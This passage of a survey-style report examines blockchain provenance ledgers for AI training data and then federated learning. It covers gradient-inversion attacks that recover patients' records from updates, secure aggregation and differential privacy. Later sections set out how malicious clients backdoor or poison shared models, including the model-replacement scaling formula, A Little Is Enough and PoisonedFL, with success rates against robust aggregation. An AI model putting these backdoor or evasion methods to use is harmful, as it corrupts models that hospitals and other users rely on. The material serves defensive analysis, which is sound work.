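*Incentive Alignment for Electricity Data Assets in China* (2026) tested a Fabric ledger that gives credits to companies that contribute data. The ledger took an average of 489 milliseconds to record a transaction at 10 transactions a second, but only 166 milliseconds at 50 a second, the highest rate tested, because the blocks filled faster. All the transactions went through. In *Performance Modeling and Evaluation of Hyperledger Fabric*, Melo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025) found that block size and transaction rate could reduce throughput by 70% and increase delay by 1,500%.

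A two-second delay hardly matters for provenance when a developer releases a model only every few months. Conflicts between transactions that update the same entry could be a bigger problem. In the electricity study, transactions that updated a few contributors' credit accounts conflicted with one another, and the main test used separate entries instead. A busy supplier's account could have the same problem, because many transactions would update it.

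A medical imaging system also registers fingerprints of a model's weights during training. *Provenance-Driven Reliable Semantic Medical Image Vector Reconstruction via Lightweight Blockchain-Verified Latent Fingerprints* (2025) reports a verification rate of 100% and a total delay of about 204 milliseconds, no longer than the delays of the models without a ledger in the same comparison.

The tamper tests are weaker evidence than their perfect scores suggest. In BladeChain and SlideChain, the researchers registered a file's hash, changed the file and found that its new hash was different. They would have got the same result if they had stored the original hash outside a blockchain. A test of the ledger itself would have a member try to rewrite or withhold entries against the wishes of the others. Hafez and colleagues did try to change old entries, and Fabric rejected the changes, but all four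 members ran on one computer under the researchers' control. Their threat model also excluded collusion by a majority and attacks on the AI model.

None of the three systems in the table faced an outside attacker, and none was in production use when its developers reported these results. *Infusion of Blockchain to Establish Trustworthiness in AI Supported Software Evolution* (2026), a systematic review, found that most of the proposals it examined included a way to trace data but gave few details about where the data came from or how its quality was checked.

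### The oracle problem

A smart contract can check a signature, a date or a link to an earlier entry, because these are in the transaction or on the ledger. It cannot check whether other information is true, so it relies on whoever supplies it. Programmers call this the oracle problem, after the "oracles" that supply a contract with facts from outside. In BladeChain's tests, for example, the ledger recorded 100 blades and their flights, all of which a simulator had invented.

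The most important case for AI is data poisoned before registration, which a ledger cannot detect because the recorded hash matches the poisoned file. A ledger would therefore have given no protection against the comments, scam pages and slanted answers that can poison a training set. It would expose an image replaced after registration, but so would the ordinary list of hashes that already protects some image datasets.

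Oda acknowledges that a customer who wants to keep receiving data without using it can register the hash of any file as a "model". This costs about 177,000 gas, or less than four cents on a rollup. The contract can confirm that the customer sent a hash, but not that the hash belongs to a model or that anyone trained the model on the data. However, the customer has signed the false claim, and the seller can demand to see the model. That might deter a company with a reputation to lose.

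In his system, the seller gives each customer a slightly different copy of the data, so that a leaked file can be traced to the customer who received it. Map coordinates, for example, are moved by about 55 metres. Because the copies have different hashes, two customers can't compare hashes to confirm that they received the same data. A dishonest seller could poison one customer's copy, and the ledger would contain valid hashes for both the original and the altered file. Oda also writes that the seller cannot frame a customer for a leak, but this seems too strong, because the seller made the customer's copy and could leak it.

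BladeChain records a model's name and version but no hash of its weights. If someone replaced the weights and kept the name, the inspection records would look the same. Adding a hash would be easy, but the members would still have to trust whoever ran the model to report the correct hash.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, lists as a misconception the belief that recorded provenance makes a model trustworthy. It argues that a record of the training data does not prove what the data contained. Even someone who knew the data exactly could not be sure how the model would behave, because its behavior also depends on the training procedure and the computers used.

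Like bills of materials, these records are more useful after someone has found poisoned data. If a seller's March instalment of data is bad, its customers can follow the links to every registered model that used it and every later version of those models. Tracing 100 generations took less than 50 milliseconds in Oda's test. Airlines could also find all the blades that a faulty model had inspected. An ordinary database could do this too, as long as the parties trusted it to be complete.

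### Stolen keys and faulty contracts

Someone who steals a supplier's private key can use the contract to register a malicious model in the supplier's name. The supplier can add a warning later but can't remove the entry. Oda assumes that nobody steals the keys, and Hafez and colleagues assume that each member gives certificates only to legitimate people.

Requiring several signatures helps only if the keys are held by separate parties. In March 2022, thieves took about $600 million from Ronin, a ledger built for an online game, after getting control of five of the nine keys that approved withdrawals. Four of the nine belonged to the company behind the game. BladeChain's prototype has a similar weakness, because one gateway server stores the credentials of different members and chooses between them partly by a label in the incoming request. Anyone who broke into that server could probably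 register false inspections in any member's name. A real deployment could give each member its own gateway.

Contracts can also contain mistakes. In 2016 an attacker used a flaw in an investment fund's contract on Ethereum to take about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency. Most of the people running Ethereum then agreed to change the ledger's balances to return the money, while a minority kept running the unchanged version. So a large enough majority can change the records on even a big public ledger.

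The algorithm printed in *Attestream* shows how easy it is to make a mistake. If a customer has missed the reporting deadline, the algorithm marks the customer as suspended and then cancels the transaction. But cancelling a transaction on Ethereum undoes its changes, so the ledger would keep no record of the suspension. Later deliveries would still fail, because they would fail the same deadline check. The algorithm also rejects early deliveries that the paper's own formula allows. Oda's tested code may handle both cases correctly, and neither mistake would let an attacker in. On a live ledger, however, fixing even a harmless mistake can mean moving every user to a new contract. Many developers avoid this by letting an administrator replace the code, but then anyone who steals the administrator's key can rewrite the rules.

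A sound contract can also stop working when the ledger's rules change. The coming price increase on Ethereum may break contracts that set a fixed allowance of gas for certain steps. According to Coin Insider's *Ethereum's Glamsterdam Upgrade Faces 2027 Delay Over Smart Contract Compatibility*, the Ethereum Foundation contacted more than 50 affected companies, and developers delayed the upgrade partly to give them time. A hospital whose provenance registry ran on Ethereum would have to keep up with such changes for as long as it needed the records.

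### Deposits, reputation, sensors and replay

Supporters of blockchains have proposed several remedies for false registrations. One is staking, in which anyone who registers a dataset puts down a deposit and loses it if the registration proves false. Suppose an attacker gains *G* from a poisoned dataset and others discover the poison with probability *p*. The deposit *S* makes the attack unprofitable only if *p* × *S* > *G*. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the deposit has to be more than 20 times the gain, which would also keep out many honest suppliers. Since the best poisoning attacks get past most filters, 5% may be optimistic. Somebody also has to decide whether a dataset was poisoned, and that person or committee becomes the central authority the ledger was supposed to replace.

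Reputation systems have the same difficulty. The electricity ledger in *Incentive Alignment for Electricity Data Assets in China* gives contributors credits and deducts them for verified misconduct, but someone has to verify the misconduct. An attacker can also supply good data for a year before supplying bad data once. Reputation probably works best on a permissioned ledger, where an expelled member can't simply return under a new name.

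Trusted sensors address the problem closer to its source. A laboratory machine with a signing key in a protected chip could sign each result as it produced it, before anyone could change it. This would make it much harder for hospital staff to alter measurements later. It would not help with doctors' notes or web pages, which have no sensor, and a camera with a valid key will sign a photograph of a screen. Attackers can also extract keys from protected hardware, as TEE.fail demonstrated.

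Verifiers can check claims about training by repeating it. In *OVIG* (2026), the developer puts Merkle roots of the starting model and the dataset on the ledger and publishes the files elsewhere, together with the random seeds, the order of the data and other settings. Verifiers can then replay the training and challenge a false claim, which is a much stronger check than accepting a hash on trust. But like other proofs of training that need the whole dataset, this method is unsuitable for patient records. It also wouldn't detect poisoned data, because a successful replay only confirms that the developer trained the model as stated.

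### Personal data and the duty to erase it

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, in certain circumstances, to have their personal data erased. Exceptions exist, such as for medical records that a hospital must keep by law, but they don't necessarily cover a copy made for fine-tuning. The right is hard to comply with if the data is on a ledger that nobody can rewrite. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* advise against storing personal data on a blockchain if this conflicts with data protection principles.

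Storing only hashes reduces the problem but does not remove it. A century has about 36,500 dates of birth, so a computer can hash them all in a fraction of a second and see which one matches an entry. The usual remedy is to add a long random number, called a salt, to each record before hashing it and keep the salt off the ledger. If the hospital later erases the record and every copy of its salt, nobody can check guesses against the remaining hash. The same method can work in a Merkle tree, where the hospital keeps the erased record's salted hash so that proofs for the other records still work. Erasing the record and its salt does not remove anything a model has already memorised from the record.

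Other details in an entry can also expose sensitive information. BladeChain permanently stores each inspector's identity, which is an employee's personal data. If the ledger held only a code for each inspector, and an ordinary database matched codes to names, the members could erase the link later. Even without names, Oda's records reveal which customers receive data and how often they train on it, which might interest competitors. He suggests using a different address for each data stream.

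Members of a permissioned ledger could also agree to delete an entry and rebuild the chain from that point. That might satisfy an erasure request, but the same members could remove evidence of a poisoned dataset in the same way.

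## Federated learning: keeping data local, and what the updates reveal

A ledger can show which data went into a model, but someone still has to bring the data together for training. Federated learning leaves the data where it is. The Google paper *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method for data on phones. Photos and typed messages are useful for training, but many people would not want a company to collect them.

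### A round of federated averaging

Suppose three hospitals want a model that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted. A coordinating server sends the model's current weights to each hospital (a client). Each client trains the model on its own records and sends back either the new weights or just the difference from the old ones (the update). The server then combines the results and starts the next round. When the clients are phones, the server selects a random fraction of them for each round.

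In federated averaging, clients with more data have more influence on the new model:

w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × wₖ

Here wₖ is the set of weights from client k, nₖ is the number of examples that client has, and n is the total number of examples across all clients in the round. If the hospitals have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records and return 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 for one weight, its new value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44.

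A simpler method, FedSGD, has each client compute one gradient per round. A gradient lists, for each weight, how much the model's error would change if that weight increased slightly. Federated averaging lets clients take many training steps before they reply. A hospital that goes through 6,000 records five times in batches of 50 takes 600 steps. McMahan and colleagues found that this reduced the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100, which matters a great deal on slow phone connections.

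All clients have to start each round from the same weights. In an experiment, averaging two digit-recognition models that had started from different random weights produced a poor model.

### What leaves the supply chain and what enters it

Federated learning removes the central pool of raw data. A thief who breaks into the coordinating server finds no patient records, and the hospitals don't have to send copies to a company that might lose them. The server can also delete each update after using it.

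Keeping the data local adds a coordinating server to the supply chain, along with software at every client and, in the case of phones, perhaps millions of devices that the developer does not control. McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that clients still have to trust the server to some extent. The client software is at least as sensitive, because it reads the raw records at every hospital. A malicious release could copy them all, much as the malicious LiteLLM releases copied passwords.

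The developer also cannot inspect the training data. The server receives only numerical updates, so it cannot filter out poisoned text, and a malicious hospital can poison the model more easily.

### Why an update can contain a patient's data

The leak is easiest to follow in a model that multiplies each input xᵢ by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant called the bias. Suppose a hospital trains it on one patient, and the error e is the model's output minus the correct answer. If training minimises half the squared error, the gradients are:

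gradient for weight i = e × xᵢ

gradient for the bias = e

Dividing the value sent for each weight by the value sent for the bias gives xᵢ, the patient's data. For a 70-year-old with a blood test result of 1.4 and an error of 0.5, the hospital sends 35 and 0.7 for the weights and 0.5 for the bias. The server divides to get 70 and 1.4. It can then run the model on these inputs and subtract the error from the output to find out whether the patient returned to hospital, which is the correct answer in this case. *SSGD* (2020) credits this observation to earlier work by Phong and colleagues.

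Training on several patients at once mixes their data. If a second patient is 40 and the model's error for that patient is −0.3, the gradients for age add up to 35 − 12 = 23 and the gradients for the bias add up to 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Dividing the first sum by the second now gives 115, which is neither patient's age.

However, a network has many neurons, each with its own weights and bias. A common type, called ReLU, outputs zero when its sum is negative, and an example that leaves a neuron at zero adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one patient in the batch activates a neuron, dividing that neuron's weight gradients by its bias gradient gives the patient's data exactly.

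### Reconstruction attacks

The attack in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019), which first drew wide attention to the problem, works without such a neuron. It starts with random noise as a guess at the training example, computes the gradient that guess would produce, and adjusts the guess until its gradient matches the real one. The attack recovered photographs almost perfectly and sentences with a few wrong words. The conditions favored the attacker because the models had random, untrained weights, the batches were small, and the researchers had changed the image network to suit the attack.

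*Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) extends exact division to larger batches. The attack finds each example that is the only one to activate some neuron, computes what that example contributed to the gradient, and subtracts it. Some neurons that two examples had activated now have only one left, so the attack can recover that example too. It repeats these steps until no neuron has exactly one example left.

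The table shows the share of a batch that a server recovered while following the rules and only looking at the gradients it received. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 contain photographs, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and HARUS contains phone motion-sensor measurements.

| Dataset | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
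| HARUS | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

The paper's conclusion claims near-complete recovery at batch sizes up to 128, but at 128 the attack achieves this on only some of the datasets. The attack also requires that the network's first layer connect every input to every neuron and use ReLU, and that the client send a single gradient. The paper leaves federated averaging, in which clients take many local steps, to future work.

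Attackers tend to recover unusual examples first, because these activate neurons that the others do not. In a hospital, patients with rare conditions might therefore be the most exposed.

Text is harder to reconstruct by gradual adjustment because there is nothing halfway between two words. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) first uses the gradient to narrow the vocabulary to words that probably occurred in the batch. It assembles these into candidate sentences and searches for a small set whose gradients add up to the observed gradient.

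With batches of 16 film reviews and GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, the attack scored 76.4 on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original wording appears in the reconstruction in the same order. A perfect match scores 100, and an earlier method scored 31.6 in the same test. The attack still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128, and substantial information when clients took several local training steps. Li and Li did not test it against full differential privacy, and they expect heavy noise or compression to hinder the attack because its first stage might discard the right words.

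### When reconstruction fails

Results for modern image models are much more reassuring. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) tested gradient matching under conditions that favour the attacker, with a single image per batch and its label already known. Of the five modern architectures they tested on full-size ImageNet images, only Swin-T gave a partly recognisable reconstruction, and adding a second image to the batch reduced that to noise. Three object detectors also resisted the attack when clients trained them normally.

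One reason seems to be that many networks rescale their internal signals using statistics from the current batch. The gradient then depends on the unknown image in a more complicated way, and an attacker starting from noise often can't tell which way to adjust the guess. The smallest detector, YOLOv8-nano, became vulnerable when clients used fixed statistics instead.

*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that gradient matching works less well with larger batches, larger images, well-trained models and several local steps.

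Most of the researchers on the Valadi study work at Scaleout Systems, a federated learning company, so they have an interest in the result. They acknowledge that they used only one target image in each setting and that the attacker had no generative model to fill in plausible detail. They also warn that the small, low-resolution networks common in medical imaging resemble the ones they found vulnerable.

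The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different attacks on different models. A consortium training a large image classifier with many local steps is probably at little risk from a server that only observes the updates. A consortium training a small network on tables of patient data, with one gradient per round, should assume that the server can recover some of the records. Language models appear to be at more risk than large image models, since attacks recovered long texts despite both large batches and local training.

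A server that breaks the rules can alter the model before sending it out, so that the clients' gradients reveal more. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes attacks of this kind that aim to work despite large batches, local training and even secure aggregation. When Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi let the server adjust the model's biases using one batch of similar data, it recovered 98.7% of a batch of 350 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 13% for a server that only observed the updates.

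Guo and colleagues consider such attacks impractical because clients can detect the changes, and they recommend that clients check the model each time they receive it. This is good advice, but it protects only the clients that follow it. Clients can also attack each other. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) describes a client that manipulates its own updates to reconstruct other clients' data.

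### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the combined update, not the individual ones. Secure aggregation hides each individual update by adding random numbers to it that cancel in the total.

Suppose clients A, B and C hold the values 5, 7 and 9. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask: 20 for A and B, 4 for A and C, and 11 for B and C. In each pair, one client adds the mask to its value and the other subtracts it.

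- A sends 5 + 20 + 4 = 29.
- B sends 7 − 20 + 11 = −2.
- C sends 9 − 4 − 11 = −6.

The server adds 29, −2 and −6 and gets 21, the same as 5 + 7 + 9. Real systems do the arithmetic on a fixed range of numbers that wraps around like a clock, so each masked value looks random. A pair of clients uses a key exchange to agree on a short secret, then expands it into a separate mask for every weight, as *DisAgg* (2026) explains.

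If C loses its connection after the clients have agreed on masks, A's and B's masks no longer cancel. The original protocol therefore has clients share pieces of their secrets in advance so the others can help the server remove the masks of anyone who drops out. On its own, this would let a dishonest server pretend that C had dropped out, collect C's masks and read C's update when it arrived. To prevent this, each client also adds a private mask, as *Turbo-Aggregate* (2020) describes. The remaining clients help the server remove either C's shared masks or its private one, but never both.

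The work grows with the number of pairs, from 45 for ten hospitals to 499,500 for 1,000 phones. A later version has each phone exchange masks with only a limited number of others.

Secure aggregation also makes reconstruction harder for a server that follows the protocol. With FedSGD, the summed gradient from ten hospitals with 60 ImageNet pictures each has the same form as the gradient of a single batch of 600. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack recovered only 1.9% of a batch that size, although they did not test it against secure aggregation.

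A dishonest server can still isolate one client's update by colluding with all the other clients and subtracting their updates from the total, or by adding fake clients whose updates it already knows. If there are only two real participants, each can work out the other's update without the server's help, because it knows its own update and receives the combined result.

The server can also send different models to different clients. If every hospital except one receives a model in which certain neurons never activate, the others contribute zero, and the total for those neurons contains only the targeted hospital's update. *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) proposes revealing the total for a weight only if enough honest clients contributed to it. However, the server would then learn which weights each client contributed to. Hospitals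 could also compare hashes of the models they received, which would expose a server that sent different models but not one that sent everyone the same malicious model.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one patient from the result, whatever attack they use. Each client first clips its update, scaling it down if its length as a vector exceeds a chosen limit, so that no contribution can have an unlimited effect. The client or the server then adds random noise in proportion to that limit. If the server adds the noise, clients have to trust it to do so.

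The strength of the protection is given by a number called epsilon (ε). For any possible set of results S,

P(S with the patient's data) ≤ e^ε × P(S without it) + δ

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. A small ε means that the result would have been almost as likely without the patient. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a patient's record was in the training data. Leaving δ aside, the table shows how certain the trained model could at most make the attacker.

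The accuracy figures come from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu and colleagues, 2016), an early experiment with centralised training on handwritten digits. Without differential privacy, the model was 98.3% accurate.

| ε | e^ε | Attacker's greatest possible certainty | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 62% | 90% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 95% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 97% |

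An ε of 8 gives only a very weak formal guarantee. Real attacks usually achieve much less than the guarantee allows, so the noise may still defeat them, but the evidence for that is the failure of known attacks rather than a mathematical proof.

Differential privacy reduces accuracy more on harder tasks, although starting from a model trained on public data helps a great deal. In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8, training from scratch. On ImageNet, they fine-tuned a model pre-trained on other images without differential privacy, and reached 86.7% with an ε of 8 and 83.8% with an ε of 0.5. The best model without differential privacy at the time was about four points above the 86.7% result.

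Adding noise without calculating a privacy guarantee (ε) is no substitute for differential privacy. Zhu and colleagues found that noise strong enough to stop their attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.3% to 45.3%. With a tenth as much noise, accuracy was 73.3%, but the attack still worked. These figures don't show how much accuracy is lost with differential privacy, because they did not clip the updates or calculate a guarantee.

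A hospital also has to consider whose data the ε protects. On phones, the guarantee usually covers everything one user contributes. Covering everything one hospital contributes would require so much noise that a consortium of ten hospitals could probably learn almost nothing. Protecting individual patients is more realistic, but it requires clipping each patient's gradient separately during local training.

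### Phone keyboards and hospital consortia

Google's Android keyboard, Gboard, is the best-known deployment of federated learning. *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction* (Hard, Rao and colleagues, 2018) describes a small next-word prediction model trained on 600 million sentences stored on 1.5 million phones. In use, it did slightly better than a model trained on Google's servers, probably because the text on the phones was more typical of what people type.

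By 2023 Google had deployed more than twenty Gboard language models trained with federated learning and differential privacy, according to *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Pretraining on public text helped keep them accurate. An earlier Spanish model had an ε of 8.9 for each user. Only two of the twenty-odd models also used secure aggregation, so users of the rest had to trust Google's server with their individual updates.

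Hospital projects involve far fewer participants. Dayan, Roth and colleagues (2021) trained a model at 20 institutions to predict how much oxygen patients with COVID-19 would need. Its average AUC was above 0.92, 16% higher than that of models trained at one site. Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) trained a model on brain tumour scans from 6,314 patients at 71 sites on six continents. It was 33% better than a model trained only on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons could target.

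These are good reasons for hospitals to work together, but the gains come from having more data, and a pooled dataset might have produced similar or better models where the law allowed one. The gains also don't measure how much the updates reveal.

Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two health care providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The project was not extended after the Swedish privacy authority concluded that the weights each provider shared might expose patient data. With only two providers, secure aggregation could not have hidden either one's update from the other. Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that participants assess each project's risks.

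### Federated training of language models

Large language models are awkward for federated learning because of their size. Sending all the weights of Saint-Luc's 470-gigabyte model would take about an hour over a one-gigabit connection, in each direction and in every round. Participants can instead keep the base model fixed, train a small set of additional weights and exchange only those. This reduces traffic but doesn't guarantee privacy. In Guo and colleagues' tests with image models, attackers who saw only these small updates could still reconstruct low-resolution pictures, but not high-resolution ones.

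A whole model can be trained this way. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) describes a ten-billion-parameter language model trained on a trillion tokens by computers on three continents, which did many training steps locally before averaging their results. But the text was public, and the purpose was to combine computers that belonged to different people. Such projects show that slow connections are manageable, but they provide no evidence about private records.

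In *FlexOlmo* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, each data owner trains a separate module at its own pace, and the developer later joins the modules into one model. An owner can have its module removed afterwards, which would be useful to a hospital that had to withdraw its data. However, the module can still contain memorised text, and the developer receives it without any other owner's data mixed in.

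Strong privacy guarantees still reduce language models' performance, even in centralized training. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained centrally from scratch with an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google reports that it performs about as well as models trained without such guarantees roughly five years earlier. A patient whose notes fill many sequences would have weaker protection than that ε suggests.

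## Federated learning: poisoned updates and robust aggregation

Secure aggregation and noise protect patients' records from the server, but a malicious client can still poison the model. The server can't inspect the training examples behind an update, so it can check only the update's numerical values.

A malicious client can poison its own records and then train on them honestly, or it can skip the training and send arbitrary numbers as its update. Made-up updates are more powerful because they aren't limited to what real data could produce, but they require more access. Anyone who types on a phone can feed it misleading text, whereas sending a false update requires control of the training software.

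### One attacker against an average

Suppose ten clients send an update for a single weight. Nine honest clients send 1 and the tenth, an attacker, sends −19. The average is (9 − 19) / 10 = −1, so the model moves in the wrong direction. An attacker who can guess what the others will send can produce any average *t* by sending 10*t* − 9. The median of the ten updates is still 1.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, used this weakness to replace the whole shared model with one that contains a backdoor. In their version of federated averaging, the server computes the next model G′ from the current model G:

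G′ = G + (η / n) × Σᵢ (Lᵢ − G)

Here Lᵢ is the model that client i returns, n is the total number of clients, and η is the server's learning rate, which controls how far the model moves in each round. The sum covers only the clients selected for that round. The attacker trains a model X that does the normal task well but has a backdoor, and wants G′ to equal X. Solving for the model the attacker has to send gives:

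L = G + (n / η) × (X − G) − Σ (Lᵢ − G), summed over the other clients

Late in training, the honest clients' changes mostly cancel out, so the last term is close to zero and the attacker can ignore it. The attacker then sends G plus n / η times the difference between X and G. If n / η is 100 and a weight is 0.40 in G and 0.50 in X, the attacker sends 0.40 + 100 × 0.10 = 10.40. The server divides the change of 10 by 100 and adds the result to 0.40, which gives 0.50.

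The researchers tested this on an image classifier with 100 clients, ten selected in each round. The backdoor made the model classify cars with certain features, such as racing stripes, as birds, so nobody had to alter a photograph to trigger it. A single malicious update raised the attack success rate to almost 100% without reducing ordinary accuracy. The rate then fell gradually. In a separate test with a word predictor, backdoors planted late in training lasted much longer than early ones, which large honest updates soon overwrote.

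An attacker who controlled just eight of the word predictor's 83,293 clients could reach an average success rate of 50%. An attacker who could only poison the clients' data needed far more clients. The paper gives the number as 400 in one place and as 2.5% of all clients, or about 2,080, in another.

### Median, trimmed mean, Krum and norm clipping

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of a minority of malicious senders. Below, *n* is the number of updates in a round and *f* is the number of malicious ones.

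The coordinate-wise median sorts the values for each weight separately and takes the middle one. If fewer than half of the updates are malicious, the result lies between the lowest and highest honest values.

The trimmed mean drops the *f* highest and *f* lowest values for each weight and averages the rest, which requires *n* > 2*f*. With at most *f* attackers, the result also stays within the range of the honest values. A malicious value above that range could survive the trimming only if the *f* values dropped from above it were malicious too, which would make *f* + 1 attackers.

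Krum treats each update as a point in space. With *n* clients, at most *f* of them attackers, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the lowest total. It needs *n* > 2*f* + 2, so with ten clients it tolerates three attackers. It guarantees that the chosen update points, on average, in roughly the same direction as the honest ones, but only if the honest updates differ little from one another compared with their length. This condition becomes stricter as the number of weights grows. A variant, Multi-Krum, repeats the selection and averages the chosen updates.

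Norm clipping, which differential privacy also uses, scales any update longer than a limit τ down to length τ. It rejects no updates, but it prevents any client from moving the average of *n* updates by more than τ / *n*. This limits the damage in one round but does not guarantee an accurate model.

The table applies the rules to the ten numbers above, with *f* = 1 and τ = 1. The accuracy figures come from *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) and are for an image classifier trained by 1,000 clients with differing data.

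| Rule | Result for the ten numbers | Accuracy in training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −1 | 86.6% |
| Median | 1 | 84.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 1 | 86.6% |
| Krum | 1 | 46.9% |
| Norm clipping | 0.8 | 86.6% |

Krum loses so much accuracy because it keeps only one client's update and discards the rest. Multi-Krum reached 86.2% in the same comparison. The median can also reduce accuracy, as it did in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word predictor, where accuracy fell from 19.3% to 16.2% without any attack.

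### Attacks that stay inside the honest range

An attacker who sends −19 is easy to outvote. A more careful one sends values that an honest client might have sent.

*SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and retest of attacks and defences, describes an attack called A Little Is Enough. Suppose 20 of 50 clients are malicious. To control the median, the attacker needs a majority of 26 values at or above the false one, so six honest values must lie above it. If the 30 honest values follow a bell curve, the top six are more than about 0.84 standard deviations above the average. All 20 malicious clients therefore send a value 0.84 standard deviations above the average, which becomes the median.

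None of these values looks unusual, yet they make every weight in the model slightly wrong in every round. The attack works better when clients' data differ. Hospitals with different patients send more varied updates, so the standard deviation is larger and a shift of 0.84 standard deviations moves the model further. A rule strict enough to reject the malicious values would also reject updates from the hospital with the most unusual patients, whose data may be the best reason to collaborate.

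Krum selects the update closest to its neighbours, which an attacker can exploit. Honest updates are noisy and lie far apart, so an attacker can get a backdoored model selected by submitting many nearly identical models close to the current one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues simulated a round with 1,000 clients and found that an attacker controlling a tiny fraction of them was very likely to be selected. Because Krum doesn't average updates, the attacker doesn't need to scale up the backdoored model.

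An aggregated update can also do harm while staying close to the average of the honest updates. Late in training that average is small, so the aggregated update can be near it and still point in the opposite direction. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, point out that limiting the change in a model's weights does not necessarily limit the change in its error rate.

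The PoisonedFL attack exploits the fact that training takes many rounds. Older attacks often push a weight up in one round and down in the next, so the effects cancel. PoisonedFL picks a random direction for each weight at the start and keeps pushing that way, in steps small enough to get past the defence. If the model stops moving in the chosen direction, the attacker concludes that the server is filtering out the updates and makes them smaller.

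The malicious clients are fake, so the attacker doesn't have to break into anyone's phone. The main experiments used 1,200 real clients and 240 fake ones. Across five datasets, with plain averaging and with each of eight defences, the attack raised the error rate by 16 to 91 percentage points. In 29 of the 45 combinations of dataset and aggregation method, the model's accuracy was close to random guessing or worse.

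### How many clients an attacker can control

Those 240 fake clients made up a sixth of the total, and many papers assume an even larger share. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that such shares are unrealistic for systems with millions of phones. Google's keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. At about $25 each, the paper's price for a cheap phone, these would cost over $6 billion. Someone who had taken over the phones by other means could make more money by stealing passwords than by poisoning the model.

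They put the realistic limit at about 0.1% of clients for an attacker who poisons data and 0.01% for one who sends made-up updates. The table shows how attacks of this size affected accuracy when the server used plain averaging.

| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | Made-up updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
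| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues call plain averaging highly robust on this evidence, which seems generous when one compromised client in 10,000 can reduce accuracy by nine or ten points. They make a stronger case for simple defences. With robust aggregation, compromising even 1% of clients reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings, and norm clipping worked as well as rules that need more computation.

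The critics' best reply is that an attacker can create fake clients much more easily than compromise real ones. *MPAF* (2022), which introduced attacks with fake clients, concedes that compromising a large fraction of genuine clients is unrealistic, but an attacker can emulate Android phones on a laptop. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator keeps fake clients out, and say that a company that can't should fix that before it deploys federated learning. So the dispute is largely about whether a server can tell a real phone from an emulated one. Two of the Shejwalkar paper's four authors work at Google, which gives them first-hand knowledge of a large system and an interest in its reputation.

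The low limits are less reassuring about backdoors, which Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoor worked against plain averaging with eight of 83,293 clients, or 0.01%, the share Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. Clipping makes the attack much harder. When the server clipped updates and added noise for differential privacy, the backdoor still worked if the attacker had at least 5% of the clients in a round. With random selection, that would normally mean controlling about 5% of all clients, or over 4,000 in the word-prediction test.

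In a consortium of ten hospitals, a single malicious member is already 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider made-up updates unlikely in such groups, where contracts bind the members and professionals maintain the software. That may be too optimistic, since professionals also maintain Trivy, LiteLLM and Hugging Face, and attackers got into all three. The hospitals would probably also run the same client software, so a malicious release could take over every client at once and leave no honest updates for any aggregation rule to pick out.

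### Retests with common conditions

Published results are hard to compare because researchers choose their own datasets, attackers and settings. *BackFed* (2025) addresses this problem with a set of standard tests for backdoors. Zhang and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences in 2,040 combinations. The table gives some of their results for handwritten digits. The accuracy columns are averages over eight attacks that used made-up updates, with clients sending one gradient per round. The last column is the average success rate of seven data-poisoning attacks, most of them backdoors, over all settings.

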